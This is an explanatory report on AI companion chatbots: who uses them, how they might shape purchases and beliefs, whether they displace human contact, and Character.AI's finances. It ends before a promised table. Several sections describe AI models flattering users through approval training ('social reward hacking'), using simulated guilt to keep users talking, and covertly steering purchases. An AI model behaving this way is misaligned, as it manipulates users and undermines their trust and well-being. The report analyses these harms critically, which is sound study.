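# AI companions: their influence on purchases, beliefs and emotions, and their effect on human relationships

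## What AI companions are and who uses them

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for a continuing social relationship, such as friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples. Companies sell general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for many tasks, from homework to computer code, and some people also use them for companionship.

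*Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026), a guide for the advertising trade, says that a session with an assistant ends once it has answered, while a companion app brings back things the user mentioned last week, raises subjects unprompted and offers no natural stopping point. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) defines companions more loosely, as any application of an AI model that prompts people to engage with it "in an emotionally meaningful way", often with a good deal of customisation. ("Parasocial" means one-sided, as in a fan's bond with a film star.) The study analysed 110 platforms from early 2025, 49 of them for romance or sex, and counted seven general-purpose assistants because people also use them as companions. California and New York have since put their own definitions into law.

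Whether a chatbot is a companion depends on how people use it as well as how it is designed, so the same ChatGPT account can be an assistant in the afternoon and a companion at night. This makes it hard to apply findings about one product to another. Replika's users chose a product with a name and a character, and what holds for them may not hold for someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets and also talks to it about a divorce. Much of the research on influence tested ordinary chatbots with which participants had no relationship.

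### What the product consists of

AI companions run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and generates a plausible continuation. On its own, the model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Rijo describes three layers that developers add to it: a persona, a memory store and a set of human-like cues.

The persona describes a character, including its name, its manner of speaking, and perhaps a past and a relationship to the user. The memory store holds things the user has said. When a new message arrives, the software typically gives the model the persona, the recent conversation and any stored facts that look relevant, and the model writes a reply in character. Suppose a user mentions on Tuesday that she is dreading a job interview, and on Thursday she writes that she is home. The software retrieves Tuesday's note, and the reply asks how the interview went. The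 question reads like concern, but it comes from a database lookup, since the model is the same on both days.

Telling the AI personal facts, feelings or experiences is what psychologists call self-disclosure. It makes the memory store useful, but it can also leave the company with a detailed record of what the user wants and fears.

Some of the human-like cues involve timing and sound. Rijo cites court documents from December 2024 that list those used by Character.AI: typing indicators, "um" and "uh", pauses that imitate a person composing a message, and a voice with tone and inflection. These cues do not improve the answer. Other cues are in the wording. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) lists humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, and ways of building a bond, such as gradually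 revealing supposed personal details and showing investment in the user. Together these make up relationship-seeking, which is behaviour that encourages users to bond with a model.

Developers can adjust how relationship-seeking a model is with little effect on how well it writes. Kirk and colleagues made five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, by changing one number that scales an adjustment to the model's internal activity. In a check with 297 people, relationship-seeking rose with that number, while the text stayed almost as coherent.

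### From ELIZA to personal agents

People confided in chatbots long before today's AI companions existed. In January 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's own sentences back into questions. ELIZA matched keywords and had no language model or memory of earlier conversations, but users still told it their troubles, which alarmed Weizenbaum. The "ELIZA effect", the tendency to credit a program with understanding, is named after it.

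Commercial companions first reached a large scale in China, where Microsoft launched Xiaoice in 2014 as an empathetic social chatbot and made it a separate company in 2020. Luka, whose founder had trained a model on the messages of a friend who had died, released Replika in 2017. Two former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021 and opened it to the public in 2022. By May 2026, according to Rijo, it had more than 18 million characters written by users and over 20 million monthly users.

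General assistants were also becoming more like companions. Kirk and colleagues used an AI model to score 100 others released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Some firms added companions explicitly. In July 2025, for example, xAI added companion characters to the app for Grok, its general assistant.

The newest products are personal agents, which act on the user's behalf as well as talk. Meta announced Muse in September 2026 and describes it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas" (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Neither company sells its agent mainly as a friend, but people already use general assistants for companionship.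 An agent with access to a shopping account can suggest a product and buy it within one conversation.

### How many people use them

Estimates of AI companion use in surveys from 2025 and 2026 range from 4% to 72%, mostly because the surveys asked different questions. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in April and May 2025 for Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that studies children and technology. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,458 teenagers surveyed that autumn for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 children aged nine and over, surveyed in March 2026. For adults, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's survey of 5,119 Americans in February 2026, and Kirk and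 colleagues surveyed 2,028 people in the UK before a trial.

| Survey | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann, US, ages 13–17 | Interacting with "AI companions" | 72% ever, 13% daily |
| McClain and colleagues, US, ages 13–17 | Ever having used chatbots for casual conversation; for emotional support or advice | 16%; 12% |
| Common Sense Media, US, ages 9–17 | Using AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | 37% of AI users, about 32% of all children |
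| Gottfried and colleagues, US adults | Ever using chatbots for emotional support or advice; for companionship | 10%; 4% |
| Kirk and colleagues, UK adults | Using AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33%, with 8% weekly and 4% daily |

The 72% figure needs the most caution. Robb and Mann described companions to the teenagers as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the term also included tools like ChatGPT. Robb told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers may have confused companions with the language models underneath, though the true number was probably still large. Pew's results support that doubt. Only 64% of the teenagers it surveyed said they used any chatbot, so it is very unlikely that 72% had used companions, unless many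 had tried one and stopped.

Pew's figures may also be too low. A teenager who spends an evening talking with an anime character could well report that as "fun or entertainment", which 47% reported, rather than as casual conversation or support. A more useful number from Robb and Mann is the 33% who had used companions for social interaction and relationships. This is less than half the headline figure and close to the share of children in the 2026 survey who discuss feelings or problems with AI.

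The gap between the British figure of 33% and the American figure of 10% among adults is smaller than it looks. The UK question combined three purposes, and people could answer yes after a single use in a year. The UK sample matched the census, but everyone in it had signed up for a study of conversations with AI, so people already comfortable with chatbots may have been overrepresented. The weekly figure of 8% is a better guide to habitual use.

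Among adults in both countries, most companionship with AI seems to take place in general-purpose assistants rather than in products sold for companionship. Of the British adults who had turned to AI in this way, 68% had used general-purpose assistants and only 5% a dedicated companion. In the American survey, 44% of adults used ChatGPT and 3% used Character.ai.

Users tend to be young. One in five Americans under 30 turns to chatbots for emotional support or advice, twice the share of all adults. Kirk and colleagues also found this use more common among younger people and heavy users of AI. The split between men and women depends on the product. Gottfried and colleagues found no difference between them in using chatbots for companionship, but Qian and colleagues used web-traffic data and found that men made up 63% to 77% of users, depending on the type of companion. Their data covered websites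 much better than phone apps, and romantic and sexual sites made up a large part of the sample.

No reliable worldwide count of AI companion users exists. The opinion article *Chatbots & AI Companions* (Chamie, 2026) repeats an estimate of 50 to 100 million active users of dedicated companions. Xiaoice's operator alone claims about 660 million users, but no auditor has checked that figure.

### Many users, few messages

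Records of what people type seem to contradict the surveys. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sorted a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic and found that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. Another 0.4% were games and role-play, according to a summary from the United Nations University. The figures for Claude are similar. Anthropic, its maker, classed 2.9% of conversations as emotional in purpose and 0.5% as companionship or role-play, according to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025).

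The surveys measure the share of people who have used AI for support, while the records measure the share of messages. If 100 users each send 100 messages, a 1.9% share is 190 messages. Those could come from 33 users who sent just under six such messages each, in which case a third of the group could truthfully report having used AI for support. They could also come from two users who wrote about almost nothing else. The message share therefore doesn't show how many people have an intense relationship with a chatbot. OpenAI's own research found emotional use concentrated in a small group of users, which suggests that the average hides a few people with very high use.

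*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 625 regular ChatGPT users. Only about a fifth said they had never used AI for social purposes, yet relationships and personal reflection made up just 3.2% of the conversations collected from the group.

Sorting by topic also misses some companionship. If someone tells ChatGPT about dinner every evening because nobody else is home, the classifier may label those messages as being about recipes. Qian and colleagues estimated that between 3.4% and 39.8% of general-assistant use is companion-like. The low figure counts only emotional conversation, companionship and role-play, while the high figure also includes small talk. The range is wide mostly because people disagree over what to count. Even a 1.9% share of ChatGPT's messages would be roughly 48 million a day, since it was handling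 over 2.5 billion.

### Correlation, randomised trials and effect sizes

Counting users is easier than finding out what the use does to them. Common Sense Media's 2026 survey contains a typical correlation, meaning that two things tend to go together. Among children who used AI daily, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time. Among those who used it less than once a month or never, 33% did. AI use may have made some children lonelier, but lonely children may also seek out AI, and trouble making friends could lie behind both. A single survey cannot separate these explanations. (It also asked about AI of every kind, search summaries included, and not about companions in particular.)

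A randomised trial can separate the effects of using AI from existing differences between users. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. With about 300 people in each group, shy people, lonely people and heavy users should be split roughly evenly, so the researchers can attribute a later difference between the groups to the assignment. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group.

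That figure is a standardised effect, meaning the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures the usual spread of scores between people. This lets researchers compare studies that used different questionnaires. On an imaginary loneliness scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, an effect of 0.10 would be 0.10 × 20 = 2 points. If the one-day group stayed at 50, the 14-day group would finish at 48. With scores in the usual bell shape, a person picked at random from the 14-day group would be less lonely than one picked from the one-day group about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. That is a small effect for any one person. It was also found by having people give up a general-purpose assistant for two weeks, among those willing to do so for $40 a week, and users of Replika might respond quite differently.

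### Three questions about AI companions

A relationship with an AI could influence what people buy and believe. Some influence is open persuasion, which offers reasons that a person can weigh. Manipulation instead deceives people, exploits a weakness or bypasses their judgement, and a companion that someone has confided in for years seems well placed to manipulate them. Sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's views or conduct whether or not they deserve it, could shift beliefs without anyone intending it.

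AI companions may receive time, attention or requests for help that would otherwise have gone to a friend, relative or colleague. Researchers call this social displacement. Alternatively, people may mostly use companions when nobody else is available.

Attachment to an AI companion is an emotional bond that can show, for instance, as sadness when conversations end. If attachment raises engagement, which companies measure in sessions, messages or minutes, then a company that earns money from engagement has a reason to design for attachment whether or not the bond helps the user.

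## Theories of how companionship could influence people and replace human contact

The argument for worrying about AI companions' influence depends on several steps. Human-like cues lead users to become attached to a chatbot, and attached users tell it more and trust it more. Whoever controls the model then has a record of what each user wants and fears, and can reach that user through a chatbot they trust. A company could use this to sell things, or a political campaign to change minds. Each step needs its own evidence, because if one is wrong, the case for the later ones is much weaker.

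### From human-like cues to a trusted voice

The first step requires people to respond socially to something they know is a machine. In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described a precedent in radio, film and television. A host looks into the camera and chats as if to one viewer, and after some months the viewer feels they know the host. Horton and Wohl called this a para-social relationship, a "seeming face-to-face relationship between spectator and performer" (quoted in Reagle, *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’*). They thought it harmless for most people, who also had an ordinary social life. It worried them only when it replaced all other relationships, or when the viewer came to believe that the host felt the same way.

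The term "parasocial" described a one-way bond that the performer controlled. An AI companion can reply to a user and ask how a job interview went, whereas a television host could not do this with a particular viewer. The term therefore fits the machine's lack of feeling better than it fits the two-way conversation.

Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the steering-vector trial, had earlier set out a theory of these bonds with several of the same colleagues in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from experiments in the 1990s in which people treated simple computers as social partners. People seemed to do this because the machine gave social cues, such as greetings or jokes, and appeared to be the source of its messages rather than a channel for someone else's. This would explain why people in the UK spend almost five hours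 a day on their phones without befriending them. For a relationship, rather than just a pleasant exchange, people also need to feel that each side affects the other, that the other can't be replaced, and that the relationship continues from one conversation to the next. An agent's memory and its ability to do things for the user provide much of this. The evidence for the theory is mixed so far. In the later trial, access to earlier chats did not make the model more likeable or engaging.

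De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that people's bonds with AI companions are attachments in the sense psychologists use for infants and parents. Such attachments have four markers: people try to stay close to the attachment figure, suffer when separated from it, turn to it for comfort, and draw from it the confidence to get on with the rest of their lives. De Freitas finds signs of all four among companion users, though the evidence for the last is limited.

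The title uses "hyper" because, in a comparison of objects, celebrities, pets, humans and AI companions, only AI companions have all seven features considered: they respond, seem to empathise, are always available, seem to have an inner life, validate, don't judge, and invite care. Friends have jobs and opinions, so they aren't always available and they sometimes judge. Pets lack empathy and validation.

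However, we can't predict how strong a bond will be by counting features. In De Freitas's own data, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were attached to, but less than a pet, which has only five of the seven features. They also felt closer to a family member than to their companion. Either some features matter much more than others or the list leaves something out, such as a body or a shared past.

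The more original part of the paper concerns the user's care for the companion. People have a second system that moves them to protect others who seem distressed, and a companion that says it will be lonely can trigger it. Leaving then means both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning something that appears to need them. De Freitas calls this caregiving-system capture. One testable prediction is that guilt appeals should keep people in the conversation longer when researchers have experimentally increased their attachment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites Flourish, a wellness companion that did not use guilt appeals, as a sign that they are a design choice.

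The next step in the theory is that attachment leads to trust and self-disclosure. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues cite studies in which people took advice more readily from those they felt close to. The advisers in those studies were human, so applying the findings to AI companions assumes that people respond to software in the same way. Disclosure may not require attachment. In the steering-vector trial, Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking raised disclosure by only about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, from a level that was already high with every version of the model. People also told ELIZA their troubles. A company may therefore be able to collect personal disclosures without building a bond, though a bond would make users more willing to take the companion's advice.

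To influence users through what they tell a companion, the company has to keep what they say, analyse it, and be free to act on it. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an early example from social media. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements, but did not deny that it could. It would have had to infer those moods from posts and pictures, whereas the user of a companion types them in.

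In the last step, knowledge and trust could change a person's decision. In *All too human?*, a survey of the risks of what he calls Social AI, the philosopher Shevlin imagines someone asking an AI they regard as a friend or lover what to buy. They may follow the advice without realising that commercial motives shaped it. This is plausible because word-of-mouth campaigns and multi-level marketing already rely on trust between friends. The influence would still fail if users discounted the advice once they suspected a motive, as many people do when a friend starts selling products.

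It is also unclear how much the personal record helps with persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) notes that experiments on personalised messages conflict, with one group finding them clearly more persuasive and another finding only small gains. But most such experiments use a single conversation with a chatbot the person hasn't used before, so they could miss an advantage that builds up over months.

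A companion's influence on values is harder for developers to prevent than its influence on purchases. They can stop a companion from telling people how to vote, but Shevlin doubts that anyone could make one neutral about everything. Conversations about novels, music, or whether to forgive a brother involve values, and people would soon tire of a companion with no view on any of these subjects.

### How training on approval produces sycophancy

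A companion could also influence its users without any advertiser or campaign behind it. The ordinary way developers train chatbots can make them sycophantic.

After a model has learned to continue text, developers usually show people pairs of replies and ask which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each reply a score. In the standard formula, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce replies with high scores.

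Suppose a user complains that her sister left a party early. One reply agrees that this was selfish, and another suggests the sister may have been tired. If raters pick the agreeing reply 60% of the time, the formula gives it a lead of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.405. Training multiplies the odds of that reply by e^(0.405 / β), where β sets how closely training keeps the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, the odds rise about 57-fold, so a chatbot that used to give the two replies equally often would now agree with the user about 98% of the time.

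So a mild preference for flattery among raters can train a model to flatter almost every time, even though nobody asked for flattery. Real training also uses other signals, including checks for accuracy and written rules, so the 98% is not a forecast for any product. But those signals can be outweighed. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had weakened the signal limiting sycophancy.

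Training on human ratings works especially badly for companionship. Raters can run code to see if it works, but they can't find out whether a user's sister was selfish, so their ratings depend more on how pleasant the reply feels. Some developers may not see this as a problem. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive as saying of a product that is always there and never criticises, "how can you not fall in love with that?"

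In social reward hacking, a model uses social cues to shape what the user wants and thinks in ways that bring short-term reward, such as longer conversations or better ratings, but harm the user's well-being over time. The name comes from AI safety, where reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not want, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases so that it has more to clean.

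The proposed remedy, socioaffective alignment, addresses a flaw in the usual approach to alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. That approach assumes that a person's wants are fixed and that their feedback accurately reports whether the AI has met them. A long relationship can change both. Someone whose AI companion has agreed with them for a year may come to want agreement, and may then rate a frank reply as cold. Their ratings would show satisfaction throughout, even though what they wanted had changed.

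Friends also change what we want, often for the better, and Kirk and colleagues accept that it is hard to separate legitimate change from undue influence. They ask whether a companion should serve what a user wants now or what would be good for them later, but leave the question open. The timing of feedback is an easier problem to address. Developers tend to measure user approval after brief exchanges, but people use companions for months, and the steering-vector trial found that the early appeal of relationship-seeking behaviour faded with use.

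### When a recommendation becomes manipulation

Whether any of this counts as manipulation depends on the definition, and philosophers don't agree on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of force.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. Influence is covert when people are not aware of it and could not easily discover it.

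Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that much manipulation is not hidden. In one of his examples, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she travels to New York, and she cancels the trip even though she knows what he is doing. Klenk instead proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons they may have for doing so.

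A woman might tell her companion for weeks that she wakes at four every morning and dreads the next day, and the companion might then recommend a sleeping aid. The two definitions classify the recommendation differently depending on how the companion makes it.

| What happens | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Careless influence (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|
| The company times the message for 4 a.m. because tired people buy, and conceals its commission | Manipulation | Manipulation |
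| The same message arrives with an "advertisement" label | Depends on whether she can tell why it came at 4 a.m. | Manipulation |
| The companion says it will worry all night unless she tries the pills | Depends on whether she believes in the worry | Manipulation |
| Nobody is paid, but approval training has favoured quick comfort | Not manipulation, since nobody intends it | Arguable |
| The companion explains the evidence, the alternatives and the commission | Not manipulation | Not manipulation, unless the company gives reasons only because they sell |

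The advertising label shows the user that someone paid for the message, but not that software chose when to send it based on what she had confided. On the hidden-influence view, an honest label would also have to disclose the targeting. Klenk would find even that disclosure insufficient. In one of his cases, a marketing expert sees through the baby-product advertisements that follow her around as she turns thirty, but still starts to doubt her decision not to have children.

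The father's fear was real when he appealed to guilt, but the companion's worry is simulated. If the woman believes the worry is real, she has been deceived, and Susser and colleagues count deception as a kind of manipulation. If she treats it as part of a game, the influence is open and is not manipulation under their definition. An open guilt trip is therefore a weaker objection to their view when the speaker is an AI, at least for users who believe its feelings are real.

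Approval training is the most important case for companions, and the hidden-influence definition doesn't cover it because no one planned the recommendation. Klenk's definition might cover it, because the company wants the woman to feel satisfied and has used a training method that ignores whether her satisfaction is based on good reasons. But his test depends on what the company cared about, which regulators and users can rarely observe.

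Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, partly address this problem by separating two harms. Process harm occurs whenever someone deliberately bypasses a person's reasoning. Outcome harm occurs only if the person then believes or does something against their own interests. If the pills are cheap and help her sleep, only process harm has occurred. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A wasted $15 would hardly qualify, but a pill that led her to put off treatment for a serious sleep disorder might.

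### Replacing people, or making up for their absence

The displacement argument starts with whether time spent with a companion replaces time spent with people. Someone who talks to a companion for 50 minutes a night loses nearly six hours of human contact a week if those minutes used to go to phone calls with friends, but none if they used to go to television.

A companion could also make other people seem worse by comparison. It answers at once, at any hour, and is never in a bad mood. After a few months of that, a friend who takes two days to reply and then talks about their own divorce may feel like hard work.

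Companion users could also gradually lose social skills through lack of practice. Shevlin calls this "deskilling", a term from research on automation, where people who rely on a machine get worse at the task it does for them. Users may get used to conversations in which no one challenges them and they don't have to consider what the other party wants to discuss. Shevlin found little evidence for this. A study of digital assistants such as Siri and Alexa found no significant link between politeness to the assistant and politeness to other adults, but few people are attached to Siri, so the result may not apply to companions.

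De Freitas adds that people have a limited amount of care to give, so a companion that seems needy may absorb some that would have gone to a relative. He suggests that older people who have lost family or pets, and so have fewer outlets for care, may be especially susceptible.

These mechanisms lead to different predictions, so researchers can tell them apart. If companions take up time that users would spend with people, human contact should recover soon after someone gives up the companion. If companions raise users' standards for friendship, users should be less satisfied with their friends, even if they see them as often as before. If users lose social skills, the effects should take longer to appear and to reverse, and teenagers would be most at risk. De Freitas's account predicts that, among users equally attached to an AI, those who feel more guilty or responsible towards it will withdraw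 more from people.

The opposing view is that companions supplement human contact where it is scarce. Shevlin, despite his worries, points to isolated users who get a form of company they could not otherwise have. A night-shift worker who chats to Replika at three in the morning, when everyone they know is asleep, may not be neglecting anyone. Companions might also help people practise social interactions, and 18% of teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey said they used them this way. If a companion gives its user a secure base, in the sense used in attachment theory, it should make them bolder with other people.

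A shy person can rehearse opening a conversation with an AI companion that never takes offence, and may well gain confidence from it. But learning to notice that someone is bored, or to apologise and mean it, requires a partner who can be bored or hurt. A sycophantic companion would be poor practice for the moments that people find hardest.

AI companionship can both supplement and displace human contact, even for the same person. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues describe how the first might lead to the second: loneliness often comes before strong attachment to an AI, and if the attachment then crowds out people, the user becomes lonelier and relies on the AI more.

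The early internet offers a precedent that supports both sides. *Internet Paradox* (Robert Kraut and colleagues, 1998) followed 169 people in 73 households during their first year or two online. They used the internet largely to communicate, yet those who used it more talked less with their families, kept up with fewer friends, and became somewhat lonelier and more depressed. The study had no comparison group without the internet, so other changes in people's lives could have contributed.

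Kraut's group reported in 2002 that the harmful effects had mostly disappeared when they followed up 208 of the original participants. In a new sample of 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television, internet use was generally associated with more social involvement and better well-being. But the gains went mainly to extraverts and people who already had plenty of support, while those with little support tended to do worse.

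Kraut's first result about the internet faded quickly, which supports the view that alarm over companions is premature. But isolated people still did badly, and they are the people companion makers most often say they help. The precedent is also less comforting because the two technologies differ. One likely reason for the improvement is that more of people's friends and relatives had come online by then, which made the internet a better way to reach them. A companion doesn't connect its user to anyone else, however many people use one. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which Kraut co-wrote, followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that heavier engagement was associated with less time spent with others in person.

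### Whether an AI can be a friend, and what loneliness is for

Much of the argument that AI companions displace human contact assumes that a companion is a poor substitute for a friend. John Danaher, a philosopher of technology, disputes this in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019). He applies the most demanding standard of friendship, Aristotle's friendship of virtue, in which two people share values and wish each other well for the other's own sake. Critics say that a robot can only fake these things, but Danaher replies that we never observe a human friend's inner life either. We infer goodwill from how someone behaves over time, and if a robot behaved the same way for long enough, we would have the same grounds for calling it a friend.

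Danaher's test is hard to apply to today's companions because behaviour is good evidence of goodwill only when nothing else explains it as well. If a company trains a model to seem caring because that keeps subscribers, the commercial motive also explains the behaviour. The test can even count against such a product, since a friend who turned out to have been taking a commission on sleeping pills would fail it because of their conduct, whatever they felt.

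Danaher also makes the more modest claim that robots that fall short of virtue friendship can still fill other roles that friends fill, and can complement friendships between people. This is much easier to accept, since most people have friends they see only for one activity, such as tennis. *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* goes further and treats friendship as a matter of degree, so that some degree of it with a social robot is already possible.

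Writing about robots for elderly patients, Alexis Elder warns in *Robot friends* (2016) against "manufacturing false friends" and recommends designs that are unlikely to fool anyone. Elder's example is Paro, a robotic seal. Few patients have ever met a seal, so they are less likely to mistake Paro for a real one than they would be to mistake a robotic baby for a real baby. Companion apps, by contrast, use typing indicators and pauses to imitate a person.

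The disagreement depends partly on what users believe. Shevlin distinguishes ironic anthropomorphism, where people knowingly play along as they do with a character in a novel, from unironic anthropomorphism, where they sincerely attribute human qualities to the AI. Hornsby's thesis on robot "quasi-friendships" draws a similar line between users who are deluded and users who are playing make-believe. The charge of deception is much stronger when users are sincere than when they are pretending. Shevlin suspects that many are sincere, and cites a survey in which two-thirds of respondents agreed at least partly that ChatGPT was conscious. He also notes that attitudes lie on a continuum, and one person's attitude may well shift with their mood.

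Paul Bloom, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, worries about the effects of AI companions even if they are excellent company. He has co-written a paper in praise of empathic AI, and Nautilus' *What’s Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025) quotes him saying that companions can "make for better company than many real people do". But in *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That’s a Problem*, Bloom (2025) argues that the discomfort of loneliness shapes people in ways they don't notice. He likens it to a toothache of the soul, according to Pereira (2025), in *In the News*. Just as a toothache gets people to the dentist, loneliness can push someone to ring a friend, or to wonder why friends have stopped ringing. MindBlog's *Losing loneliness* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Bloom also values solitude as "the engine of independent thought", and a companion that is always within reach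 leaves less of it.

The argument that loneliness pushes people to seek company, and that relieving it may stop them, is strongest for people who can do something about being lonely. A first-year student who knows nobody lives near many potential friends, and may not meet them if a companion makes the first month less lonely. Loneliness can't serve the same purpose for a housebound 90-year-old woman who has outlived her friends, and it would be cruel to withhold relief from her. John Cacioppo and his colleagues found that long-term loneliness tends to make people more alert to rejection, which leads many of them to withdraw. A companion that eased their loneliness might make it easier for them to approach others, or it might remove their last reason to try.

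## What company finances and advertising show about design incentives

Every reply from an AI companion costs money to generate, so a company doesn't automatically profit when people talk to its companion for longer. That depends on how the company earns money, because subscriptions, in-app purchases, advertising and data each make a different kind of use profitable.

### What each source of income rewards

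A subscriber pays the same for ten minutes a month as for two hours a day, and the heavier user costs far more to serve. A subscriber who never opened the app and never cancelled would therefore be the most profitable. But people tend to cancel things they don't use, so the company needs them to use the app enough to maintain the habit, and it gains most if they form a bond that makes cancelling feel like a loss.

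The features a company charges for also affect its design incentives. Character.AI offers basic chat for free and charges $9.99 a month for extras such as voice and faster replies, according to *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue* by Sacra, which researches private companies for investors. Replika charges for voice calls, role-play and relationship modes. A Replika user who grows fond of the free companion has to pay to change the type of relationship, so Replika has a more direct reason than Character.AI to encourage fondness.

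In-app purchases are one-off payments, for example for extra messages or a virtual gift. They reward a company more for creating moments of strong feeling than for adding hours of use. In mobile games, a small minority of players provides most of the money. If companions follow the same pattern, the most attached users will be the most profitable.

Of the four ways of making money, only advertising directly brings in more revenue when users spend more time, because a longer conversation has room for more ads. The extra time is profitable only if those ads bring in more than the replies cost to produce.

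A company that profits from users' data has an incentive to encourage them to talk about themselves. It can use their conversations to choose ads, to train models, or as an asset when it sells the business. For choosing ads, ten minutes of conversation about a divorce may be more useful than three hours of role-play about pirates.

Start-ups also depend on investors, who can reward long use even when each hour of it loses money. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, when it had little revenue but a devoted audience. Karandeep Anand, its chief executive in 2025, said users spent an average of 80 minutes a day chatting with its characters. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* compares that with 95 minutes for TikTok and 70 for Instagram.

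### Character.AI's accounts

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, which in the US lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. The next day Colin Adams, the new chief executive, filed a sworn declaration about the company's finances. The declaration is unusually good evidence on the economics of an AI companion, since private companies rarely publish such figures.

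Character.ai's subscriptions brought in about $0.6 million in January 2024 and $2.8 million in August 2026, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). The company added advertising in mid-2025, with early advertisers including Yelp and Webtoon. Monthly advertising revenue grew from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, when total monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million.

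Character.AI also introduced in-app purchases in early 2026. Subscriptions and advertising account for the full $5.3 million, so the purchases either earned very little or were counted as subscriptions or advertising.

Costs were much higher. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing the news site 404 Media's account of the declaration, reports that compute, the processing power that runs the models, cost $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. From January to August 2026, compute cost $56.1 million, or about $7 million a month. Salaries and benefits cost about another $2.5 million.

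The company had saved money by renting cheaper chips and by adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, instead of building its own. It was still losing $8–9 million a month in August.

The same declaration gives about 12 million monthly users, well below the 20 million that press reports usually quote, and states that active users spend about 120 minutes a day on the service. Character.AI began restricting under-18s from open-ended chat in October 2025, and it is unclear whether either figure dates from before or after that change. The average time also does not show why people stayed. Some may have been writing stories for fun, while others may have been unable to stop.

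These accounts suggest that longer use by people who didn't pay was bad for the company. Advertising earned $2.5 million in August, while compute cost an average of about $7 million a month in 2026, so advertising brought in roughly 36 cents for every dollar spent on compute. This ratio is rough because paying subscribers used some of the compute, and some may have been used to train models. If an extra hour of free chat earned and cost about as much as the average hour, persuading free users to stay longer would have increased the loss, unless some of them later subscribed.

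This could change quickly. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* reports that an improvement in January 2026 halved the cost of each token, the unit of text that models read and write. If advertising revenue doubled and compute costs halved, each dollar spent on compute would bring in about $1.43, and every extra hour of conversation would be profitable. So the incentive to prolong conversations that carry ads gets stronger as models get cheaper to run.

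### How many subscribers it would have taken

At $9.99 a month, Character.AI needed about one million subscribers, or 5% of its 20 million users, to cover $10 million in monthly computing costs. Its peak monthly subscription revenue of $2.8 million implies about 280,000 subscribers, or 1.4% of users. On these figures, it needed three to four times its peak number of subscribers to cover computing alone.

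The first of those figures is a cost from 2025, while the second is revenue from August 2026, when compute was cheaper. The number of users is also uncertain. The table shows the same calculation with the 2026 costs and with the declaration's 12 million users. Its estimate of total operating costs is the August loss plus the August revenue.

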